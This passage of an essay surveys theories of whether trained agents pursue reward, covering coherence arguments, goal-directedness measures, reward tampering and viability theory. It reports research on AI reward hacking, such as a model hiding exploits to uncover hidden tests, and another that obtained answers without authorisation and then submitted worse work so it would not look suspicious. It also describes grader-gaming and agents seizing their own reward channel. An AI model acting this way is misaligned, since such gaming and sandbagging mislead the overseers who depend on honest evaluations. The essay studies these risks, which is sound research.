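People nevertheless judge one another's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. We rely on the same assumptions to explain why a mouse leaves a full bowl of food to wander through an empty maze. One observer may say that it wants food but plans badly, another that it wants novelty and plans well, and a third that it is keeping its options open. Each observer can explain everything the mouse does if they are free to choose both what it wants and how it errs.

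### Do coherent agents have goals?

People who study the risks of advanced AI have had a similar dispute about utility. It concerns coherence arguments, which start from how inconsistent preferences can harm those who have them. Suppose a woman prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. If she has a banana, she will pay a penny to swap it for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to get her banana back. A capable agent would presumably get rid of such preferences. If its preferences came to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, it would act as if it maximised expected utility. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) reconstructs a version of the argument which concludes that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, meaning that it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured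 outcomes more likely.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that coherence doesn't imply this. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises his argument that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. The woman, for example, may enjoy swapping fruit enough to pay for it.

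In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace replies that coherence arguments can give an agent reason to avoid behaviour that they permit, as the fruit example suggests. If the woman also wants her pennies for something else, each round of swaps leaves her with less to spend on it, so she has a reason to stop even though continuing would violate no axiom.

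A utility function that depends only on which fruit she ends up with and how many pennies she has left can't fit her behaviour, so requiring coherence does rule out some behaviour. But if the function can also depend on the swaps themselves, there is always one that fits, whatever she does.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step, arguing that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid choices that are worse by their own standards. A woman might consider neither a judge's career nor a musician's better, even with £100 a year added to the judge's pay. She might then give up the better-paid post of judge to be a musician, and later give that up to be a judge without the £100. But she can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Critics reply that this rule gradually completes her ranking, since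 once she has given up the better-paid post, she will always choose music over the ordinary one. Even so, she has avoided the loss without starting with a complete ranking.

Coherence may also be only one of several stable ways to organise a mind. The forum post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* suggests that an economy may be another. It has no fixed utility function and violates independence. If a flood is possible, people who fear floods spend money preparing for one. If no flood comes, they have less money left and so less influence over what the economy produces. The mere possibility of a flood has therefore changed the economy's preferences in the case where no flood comes. Economies still become more capable over time, though the post concedes that it has no mathematical account of how they hold together.

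### When a reward does explain something

The best answer to these triviality results is that a reward explains behaviour when it is much simpler than the behaviour and also predicts what the agent will do in new settings. Consider a mouse in a maze of 100 squares that can move in four directions. Writing down an arbitrary policy takes 2 bits per square, or 200 bits in total, and a reward for following that policy takes the same 200 bits. But if the mouse always takes the shortest route to the cheese, we need only about 7 bits to name the cheese's square, plus a general method for finding shortest routes that we can reuse in every other maze. If we then move the cheese, we can use the short description to predict where the mouse will go, while the reward copied from the policy still favours the old route.

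This answers Shah's objection better than it answers Armstrong and Mindermann's. A short description can show that the mouse's behaviour centres on the cheese, but a mouse that hated cheese and was as bad as possible at avoiding it would take the same path. To rule that mouse out, we have to assume that animals are generally good at getting what they want. We can't infer this from the mouse's path, but it is a reasonable assumption because natural selection tends to remove animals that aren't.

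*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of answer into a measurement. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict an agent's actions using a utility function than by guessing at random.

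A utility function by itself doesn't predict how well an agent will pursue it. So for each level of success that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues find the most random policy that achieves it, which builds in as few extra assumptions as possible. In an MDP these policies choose an action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)). Here Q(s,a) is the value of the action to an agent that will go on choosing in this way, with a bonus for keeping its later choices random, and β represents competence. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. MEG uses the value of β that predicts the agent best:

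MEG = max over β of E[ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ|sₜ) − log(1/n) ) ]

The average is over what the agent actually does, and n is the number of actions it can choose from.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. It gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model gives this move a probability of 0.8, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores the maximum, 0.69, and one that goes there half the time scores 0. Doubling the utilities doesn't change MEG, because the best-fitting β halves.

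A mouse that goes *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. They note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

They tested the measure in a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. Goal-directedness fell towards zero as they made the agent's actions more random. They also measured optimal agents while enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true reward fell as the goal grew, because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming at the goal. But the score stayed high when the algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function. The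 agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the true reward did.

To avoid the triviality results, a researcher has to leave the agent's own actions out of the utility function, because otherwise every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a language model, whose goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us very little. The result therefore depends on which variables the researcher chooses and on the setting in which she observes the agent. MEG tests predictions only in the situations that arise in that setting, so a goal that predicts the agent's behaviour well in one environment could fail to do so in another.

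One of their theorems bears on whether food is an end or a means. If an agent's actions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. So if what a mouse does today affects its freedom to move next week only through whether it eats, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards eating as towards moving freely. We should therefore expect a high score for food whether the mouse eats for the sake of eating or to stay free to move next week. The measure also works against theories in which agents value variety. When every action is equally safe, an agent that varies its actions for the sake of variety chooses at random and scores 0 for every utility function.

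### Who chooses the reward

We can ask a machine's designer what its reward is, but the designer's choice may be fairly arbitrary, as with the robot vacuum cleaner. Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, describe an engineer who has to choose a reward for a robot that washes dishes. She could reward it for the number of clean, unbroken dishes per hour, with more for delicate glasses or heavy pots. She might also want the robot to be quiet and to save energy. She then has to decide how much weight to give noise relative to a clean wine glass, and the task of washing dishes doesn't determine the answer. If someone later moves the robot to a student canteen that has no delicate glasses, she may wish she had chosen differently.

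A comment on the forum post about minds describes the same difficulty in designing a vase. The designer wants it to be strong, light, cheap and beautiful, but an optimisation program needs these qualities weighted into a single score. She may not know how much strength she would give up for lightness until she has compared several vases, each the best by a different standard. In that case, the weights record a preference that she formed only while designing the vase.

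In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues suggest that a kitchen robot maximising cleanliness would develop perception, memory and even the social skill of persuading children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that the robot might equally get rid of the children. To prevent this, a person has to add constraints and revise them when the family gets a parakeet. Much of the intelligence in the robot's good behaviour then comes from whoever wrote the reward.

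These cases show that engineers choose rewards for their own convenience, but animals could still have a fixed reward that natural selection gave them. The alternative that Moreno-Bote and colleagues favour also involves choices. Their agent maximises a sum of uncertainty about actions and uncertainty about what follows, and someone has to set their relative weight and the discount. Two or three numbers leave much less room for fitting than a separate reward for every state and action, but a researcher still has to fix them before looking at the behaviour.

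We also partly choose where the agent ends and its environment begins. The textbook convention that reward comes from outside the agent doesn't settle this. If we treat a mouse's brain as the agent, its stomach is part of the environment, and the signal that the stomach is full can be a reward from outside. If we treat the whole mouse as the agent, it gets cheese from outside but no numerical reward. Both descriptions can predict the same movements.

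### Can behaviour raise reward without aiming at it?

*Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) argues that some behaviour raises reward without being driven by it. Precup also co-wrote "Reward is enough", and the new paper presents itself as a refinement of that hypothesis. It claims that reward is "not quite enough" in worlds where the agent's present state doesn't contain everything it needs to know.

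If the state is Markov, an agent only has to find the best sequence of actions. Otherwise it also has to put together a usable state, which it can do partly by changing its surroundings. For example, a cook lays out the ingredients before starting, and a person with a poor memory writes down an address. Harutyunyan and colleagues call such actions "spatial", following the cognitive scientist David Kirsh, who contrasted them with planning a sequence of steps in time.

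They agree that laying out the ingredients may and should lead to more reward. But they don't think maximising reward is the principle that produces the behaviour, because a well-organised workspace is part of what makes it possible to pursue reward effectively. They call organising "constitutive" of successful action, rather than a means to it.

Their practical reason is that an agent can struggle to learn useful behaviour from reward alone. Writing a note earns nothing at the time and helps later only if the agent reads the note and acts on it. An agent that doesn't represent the note as part of its state can't connect the two events, and the difference the note makes appears as noise in the Bellman equation. The agent might discover note-taking by luck, after a great deal of random exploration, but it can't learn it reliably. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that engineers already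 compensate for this by routinely training deep learning systems on extra objectives, alongside reward, that shape how the systems represent their situation. They conclude that where the state isn't Markov, intelligent behaviour needs a second principle as well as reward.

They call this principle coherence, meaning a good fit between the agent and its surroundings. (This is unrelated to coherence arguments about preferences.) One of their examples comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. Another example is the video game Tetris, where even expert players rotate the falling pieces on the screen more often than they need to, although they could rotate them in their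 heads.

To express coherence mathematically, the paper replaces ordinary numbers with complex numbers, which have a size and an angle. In many learning systems, the value of an action is a sum of features of the situation multiplied by weights that the agent has learned. If a feature φ and a weight w are complex, with an angle θ between them, their product (taking the conjugate of w) is

w\*φ = |w||φ| (cos θ + i sin θ)

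The real part is the value the agent tries to increase, and the imaginary part represents how badly the agent and its surroundings fit together. With sizes of 1 and an angle of 60°, the real part is 0.5 and the imaginary part is about 0.87. If the agent reduces the angle to 0, by learning or by rearranging its surroundings, the real part rises to 1 and the imaginary part falls to 0. So an action can increase value without bringing in any reward.

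The paper describes this as a sketch. It contains no algorithm or experiment, and it leaves open how the usual methods would work with complex values, which have no natural order and so no obvious maximum.

A defender of reward, whom Harutyunyan and colleagues would call an instrumentalist, has several answers. One is to enlarge the state, as for the coffee robot. Including the complete history would always work, as they acknowledge, but here it is enough to add the contents of the notebook. The policy that maximises reward then includes writing notes if they help. Suppose that the effort of writing down the address reduces Otto's reward by 1, and that without the note he gets lost half the time, which reduces it by 10. Writing then raises his expected reward by 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, so reward alone explains why he does it. Rotating a Tetris piece on the screen may likewise be quicker or less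 tiring than rotating it mentally. Researchers have modelled such choices as decisions that weigh the time and effort of thinking against its benefits.

Harutyunyan and colleagues reply that this replaces one hard problem with another. The agent would have to know what resources its own thinking uses, and would have to decide how much to think about how much to think, which could lead to an infinite regress. Even so, reward can still be the goal when a problem is hard to learn from reward. If engineers add an extra objective because it leads to more reward, an instrumentalist can count it as a means. The formalism also gives her some support, because the agent still tries to maximise the real part of its value, and fitting in better with its surroundings matters to it through that part.

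The two sides therefore agree on much of what a successful agent would do, but disagree about what causes it to do so. The test that would distinguish the two squirrels could help here too. An agent first works where a tidy workspace helps. Tidying then becomes useless and a slight hindrance, and the agent has time to learn this. If it tidied only for reward, it should stop. If it continues, an instrumentalist can still say that tidiness was rewarding all along, but she would have to add that reward to her explanation after seeing the result.

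## Do systems trained on reward come to pursue reward?

The engineers who train a neural network write its reward themselves, so they don't have to guess it as an observer of an animal does. But the trained network may not aim at that reward, so the mechanistic claim could still be false of it. We can look at how training works, and researchers have begun to test the claim on trained models.

### What reward does to a network

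A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. In policy-gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, the network takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each action. After it has acted, the training program changes the weights. In the simplest version, the change is

Δw = α G ∇ log π(a|s)

Here α is the step size, G is the return that followed the action, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of weight change that raises the action's log-probability fastest. A positive return therefore makes the action more likely in similar situations.

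Suppose a network has a single weight w and goes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and otherwise left. Training starts at w = 0, where both moves are equally likely. For a move to the right, the gradient of log p is 1 − p. If the network goes right, the return is 1 and the learning rate α is 1, then w rises to 0.5 and p to 0.62. A second rewarded move raises p to 0.71. If the first return had been 10, p would have risen to 0.99 after one move. The reward affects the size of the change but is never an input to the network. If we switch the reward off after training, the network goes right as often as before.

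Suppose the network has two inputs, each with its own weight. One input is 1 when a coin lies to the right, and the other is 1 when the end of the level lies to the right. If the coin is always at the end, every update changes both weights by the same amount. The network then heads for coins and for the ends of levels equally, although the designer rewarded only coins.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave the only reward, worth 10, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced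 this failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also collected coins elsewhere.

The share of coins collected can hide the failure, because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In another rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at staying alive.

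In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. Training on reward had produced an agent that pursued keys, a means to reward, even when it had no use for more.

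### Turner's argument

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent optimises. By a "reward optimiser" he means an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. One of his examples is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The argument goes roughly as follows:

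1. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it. While the robot is clearing up, these are mostly about rubbish and bins.
2. A press can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the robot already had such thoughts and they helped to produce its behaviour. If it learns about the button later, it has no trained tendency to press it.
3. Selecting the robots that earn the most reward doesn't select for wanting reward in particular, because it favours whatever goes along with reward just as strongly. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet it didn't produce animals that aim at genetic fitness.
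4. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest return, but they assume much more exploration than a real agent can afford. A person doesn't have to try cocaine merely because it would be very rewarding.
5. A robot that has come to care about clearing up rubbish, and that understands its own training, can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead. It therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

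The mathematics of the update supports the first two steps. The third shows only that selection doesn't guarantee a reward optimiser, but selection could still often produce one. The last step assumes the robot's aims are settled before it learns how to get reward directly.

Turner restricted the argument to policy-gradient methods in which the agent has no model of its environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an internet forum, reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. AlphaZero, for example, searches through possible continuations of a game for moves that are likely to win. It represents the expected result and uses it to choose moves, so the mechanistic claim is close to true by construction. Even so, AlphaZero aims at winning positions on a board and does not represent the computer that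 records the +1 for a win.

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments, which assumed that a network would have learned nothing about reward early in its training, so other aims would form first. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can be present from the start, and training can strengthen them like any others. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is natural to expect because the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary reasoning about means. Turner now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously.

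### Why a capable learner might take over its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about an idealised agent that must learn its goal from its observations. If we send it a large reward to indicate that we like something about the world, the agent may conclude that we liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

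Suppose a robot cleans a floor every day, and a supervisor who finds it clean types 1 into a terminal. The robot's experience fits the hypothesis that clean floors bring reward. It also fits the hypothesis that reward is whatever number comes from the terminal. This second hypothesis can't be wrong, because the number from the terminal is the reward the robot receives. To test which is right, the robot can leave the floor dirty and type in a 1 itself. If it receives a reward of 1, the clean-floor hypothesis is wrong.

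An agent that plans ahead may find this experiment worth trying. Say that cleaning earns 0.9 a day on average, because the supervisor sometimes finds a spot, and that typing would earn 1 a day if the terminal hypothesis is right. At γ = 0.9, cleaning forever is worth 9 and typing forever is worth 10. If the terminal hypothesis is wrong, the robot earns nothing on the day of the test and then goes back to cleaning, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The test is worthwhile if the robot gives the terminal hypothesis a probability above about 0.47. At γ = 0.99 the three values are 90, 100 and 89.1, and a probability above about 0.08 is enough. (This assumes that nobody notices and stops the robot.)

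Cohen and colleagues and Turner can both be right, because they describe different agents. Cohen and colleagues' agent treats reward as evidence about its goal and plans to get as much of it as possible. They say their argument depends on "a few assumptions", and the most important one here is that training produces an agent of this kind. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, likewise studies the conditions under which an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward process. It is an empirical question whether the networks that companies now train resemble the agent Cohen and colleagues describe.

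### Three motives for the same behaviour

Most of the evidence from current models concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. For example, a model asked to write a program may write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. At least three motives could lead it to do this.

It might seek the reward signal, the number that the training program records. It might seek a high score on the task as graded, which means satisfying whatever checks the work. Or it might have a habit of special-casing tests, which reward once reinforced and which no longer depends on any expectation about grading. The motives lead to different behaviour if circumstances change:

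| Motive | The model learns that the grader now rewards something else | The model could overwrite the recorded reward and skip the task |
|---|---|---|
| The reward signal | Changes its behaviour | Overwrites it |
| A high score as graded | Changes its behaviour | Does what the grader checks |
| A reinforced habit | Carries on, until further training changes it | Carries on |

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris developed the "behavioral selection model" to predict which motives training will favour. It is used to work out which patterns of thought will survive into the finished system because of how they influence an AI's behaviour in training. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three candidates. "Fitness-seekers" want reward, or the influence that comes from being selected, for its own sake. "Schemers" want that influence as a means to some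 other long-term goal. "Kludges" have a mix of aims that happened to work in training, such as hard-coding test cases or flattering users.

The best-adapted reward-seeker and the best-adapted kludge would behave identically in training, so we can't tell from training results which we have. But a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as they became available, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue strategies very different from those that worked in training. The post acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives, and that this might be the main influence on them.

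### Cheating and thinking about the grader

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated on the software it uses to run models as agents. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. It cheated so often that the overall result was hard to interpret. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model could complete, half the time, tasks that take humans 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

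This is good evidence that the model wasn't simply trying to do what its users wanted, but weak evidence that it was seeking the reward signal, because an evaluation normally gives no reward and changes no weights. We would expect a model that is trying to pass hidden tests to look for them, but the search could also be a habit from training tasks where it worked.

Models' written reasoning gives some further information. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several companies. Early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their output to it. Claude Mythos once gained access to the correct answers without authorisation, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

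Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, writing for OpenAI in March 2026, found that reasoning about grading and oversight, which they call "metagaming", increased during part of the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. A critical reply, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, points out that Schoen and Nitishinskaya also reported that the rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low over the same period, and that they consider such reasoning broadly useful and not harmful in itself.

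A model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found GPT-5.6 Sol far less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to state that it was being tested. The newer model may have recognised tests less often, or only mentioned them less often. The forum post *From personas to intentions* argues that behaviour on familiar prompts can't settle such questions, and that researchers also need to examine models' internals and intervene in ways that make competing motives produce different behaviour.

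Anthropic has looked for internal representations of a grader in its models. Højmark and colleagues report that, in about 5% of a sample of Claude Opus 4.8's training episodes, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one. When researchers suppressed the grader representation in a later model, Claude Fable 5, during training tasks, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is close to what the mechanistic claim requires, since the model represented the grader internally and that representation affected its behaviour.

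### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test to distinguish score-seeking from habit. They changed a model's background beliefs about what the grader likes by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and company memos. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader likes doesn't work well, because the model may recognise a test and choose the answer it thinks the evaluators want.

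Researchers trained two copies of each model on different documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both styles are acceptable, and the documents didn't show any AI responding to the preferences, so if each copy then writes in the style its graders reward, it is using what it learned about grading. Without the conflict between graders and users, a helpful model might choose the graders' style on the assumption that users like it too.

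To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, its results slightly favoured the grader even for the version trained to please users. The researchers attribute this to that version's incomplete training.

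They then applied it to four stages of o3's reinforcement learning, again without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the other parties.

One experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The rate was 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants finished tasks. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late version broke the promise almost 87% of the time before reading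 any documents, so most of the effect came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A fixed habit of breaking promises wouldn't have weakened for that reason.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks that allowed cheating. This training raised gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points, but raised Kimi K2.5's only from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned the exploits the models had learned, so at least gpt-oss-120b had learned something more general than those exploits.

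These results are the strongest evidence so far for score-seeking, but the trend over training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on invented documents might also change more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in one setting but not another.

### How far the effects of reward spread

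Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied what happens when reward conflicts with principles a model has already learned. They trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation, then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They measured cheating with programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of these problems, the coding tasks raised the rate of cheating from 3% to 38% in a model that had not been trained on the constitution. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat.

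But on written tasks with an obvious scoring flaw, such as a thank-you note marked by counting words like "grateful", the models with a constitution continued to cheat less than the original model. This result fits a habit of cheating on coding tasks better than a general pursuit of high scores. It isn't decisive, because these models had cheated less on the written tasks to begin with.

In a second experiment, rewarding the original model for answering harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems raised its rate of harmful answers from 8% to 82%. The models with a constitution took longer to reach about the same rate. In 92% of their harmful answers, they first reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34%. Reward changed what the models did, but the reasons they gave were about what the rules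 meant. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training of this kind may have contributed to recent incidents in which models broke rules they knew.

Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that rewarding models for unintended behaviour can make them misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers can partly prevent this with "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompt asks for the behaviour that would otherwise count as cheating. The model then earns the same reward for the same action but generalises differently, so the reward alone doesn't determine what it learns to pursue. Neither a habit of special-casing tests nor a desire for reward would explain misbehaviour in unrelated situations that offer no reward.

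Direct evidence that models seek the reward signal is much weaker. Turner points to an Anthropic experiment in which researchers led Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in well under 1% of trials. Turner would accept that a model is a reward optimiser if, after ordinary training, it tried to influence the reward signal and, across varied tasks, chose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70% of the time. The experiments with invented documents don't meet this standard, because a model that changes its coding style to please a grader is still doing the task.

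They also can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might seek approval to avoid modification, to preserve its options or to gain influence later. Reward would then be a means of keeping future actions open, as the rival theories say food is for animals. To find out, researchers could teach a model that a grader will still mark its work but that the mark can no longer affect what happens to it. The model should keep trying to earn good marks if it wants them for their own sake, and stop if it wanted them only to keep its options open.

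## Can staying viable take the place of reward?

An animal dies if it gets too cold, too dry or too low on energy. A theory of behaviour can start from these limits instead of from a reward. It then has to explain why animals do more than avoid death, and whether reward is still needed.

### Staying within limits

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, in his 1952 book *Design for a Brain*, used the term "essential variables" for the quantities that an animal must keep within limits to survive, such as body temperature and blood sugar. He thought behaviour was adaptive if it kept them within those limits. To show how simple a mechanism could do this, he had built the homeostat, a machine made of four connected units, each with a moving needle. If a needle swung too far from the centre, a switch changed that unit's settings at random, and kept changing them until all the needles settled near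 the centre. The homeostat had no score to maximise and responded only to whether each needle was within its limits.

It may be too late for an animal to act even before a variable leaves its limits. A car speeding towards a cliff five metres away hasn't crashed yet, but its driver can no longer prevent the crash. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory to deal with such cases. Its central concept is the viability kernel, the set of states from which some course of action keeps the agent within its limits for ever. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safe Value Functions* that an agent that leaves the kernel will fail within a finite time whatever it does.

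If there are finitely many states and nothing happens by chance, we can find the kernel by pruning:

1. Start with all the states that are within the limits.
2. Remove every state from which all the available actions lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

Suppose a forager lives on a line of squares with food at one end. Its state is its distance from the food, d, and its energy, e. At each step it can move one square towards or away from the food, or stay put, and each option uses 1 unit of energy. Any step that ends at the food restores its energy to 5 units, even if the step used its last unit. If its energy reaches 0 anywhere else, it dies. With distances from 0 to 7 and energies from 1 to 5, there are 40 states in which it is alive.

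The first round of pruning removes the states in which the forager has 1 unit of energy and is at least two squares from the food, because its next step will kill it. The second round removes the states in which it has 2 units and is at least three squares away, because every move from them leads to a state removed in the first round.

| Round | Energy in the removed states | Distances removed | States left |
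|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 to 7 | 34 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 to 7 | 29 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 to 7 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 to 7 | 22 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 to 7 | 20 |

A sixth round removes no more states, so the kernel is the set of states with e ≥ max(d, 1). In these states the forager is alive and has at least 1 unit of energy for every square between it and the food.

Away from the food, the forager's spare energy is e − d. Moving towards the food leaves this unchanged, staying put lowers it by 1, and moving away lowers it by 2. A forager with at least 2 units to spare can do any of these and remain viable, while one with nothing to spare has to move towards the food. Viability rules out some actions but doesn't rank the rest. A forager that stays on the food for ever is just as viable as one that keeps making short trips. In the three-door example, viability likewise rules out the exit but gives the agent no reason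 to prefer the room to the cell. A reward of 1 for every step alive had the same result.

The kernel also requires survival to be certain. If the food is missing one time in a thousand, a long enough run of bad luck will eventually starve the forager wherever it starts, so survival isn't guaranteed from any state. Because every real animal eventually dies, applying the idea to animals means asking whether they can survive for some period with some probability. The theory doesn't specify which period or probability to use.

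### Can a penalty for dying do the same job?

A defender of reward might say that this amounts to giving death a large negative reward. Engineers often penalise failure without knowing whether the penalty is large enough, or whether it interferes with the task. Massiani and colleagues prove that above some finite penalty, every optimal policy avoids failure whenever it can and earns as much reward as any safe policy could. A larger penalty does no harm, since an agent that stays in the kernel never incurs it.

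The theorem assumes that nothing happens by chance, that rewards are bounded, and that there is a limit to how long an agent can last once it has left the kernel. This last quantity matters a great deal. Suppose an agent earns nothing while it stays in the kernel, but if it leaves, it earns 1 at each of the next T steps and then dies and pays a penalty p. Leaving is worth

(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) − γᵀp

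At γ = 0.9, the agent stays in the kernel only if the penalty exceeds about 7 when T is 5, 72 when T is 20, and 1,930 when T is 50. At γ = 0.5 and T = 20, the penalty has to exceed 2 million, because the agent then gives almost no weight to something 20 steps away.

In one of Massiani and colleagues' simulations, a satellite had to avoid both crashing and drifting out of radio range. When they gave it a reward of 1 at each step for being near the right height, regardless of its speed, they needed a penalty of 111 to keep it safe, because it could earn reward while moving too fast to be saved. When they rewarded it only for being at the right height with no vertical speed, any penalty above zero was enough.

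If the reward is 0 everywhere except for a penalty on failure, the states with a value of 0 are exactly those in the kernel. Suppose the forager receives −1 for dying and nothing otherwise. With 2 units of energy and four squares to go, it will die on its second step, so at γ = 0.9 its value is −0.9. With 2 units and two squares to go, it never has to die, so its value is 0. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) similarly concludes that the problem of survival reduces to reinforcement learning with a particular reward, even if the agent can't observe its whole state.

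A penalty for running out of power solves part of the problem of the moving lock, where a penalty for entering certain rooms became useless once someone changed which rooms were traps. If a trapped robot would run out of power, the designer can leave the robot to work out which rooms to avoid. But if the trap has a charger in it, the penalty gives the robot no reason to stay out.

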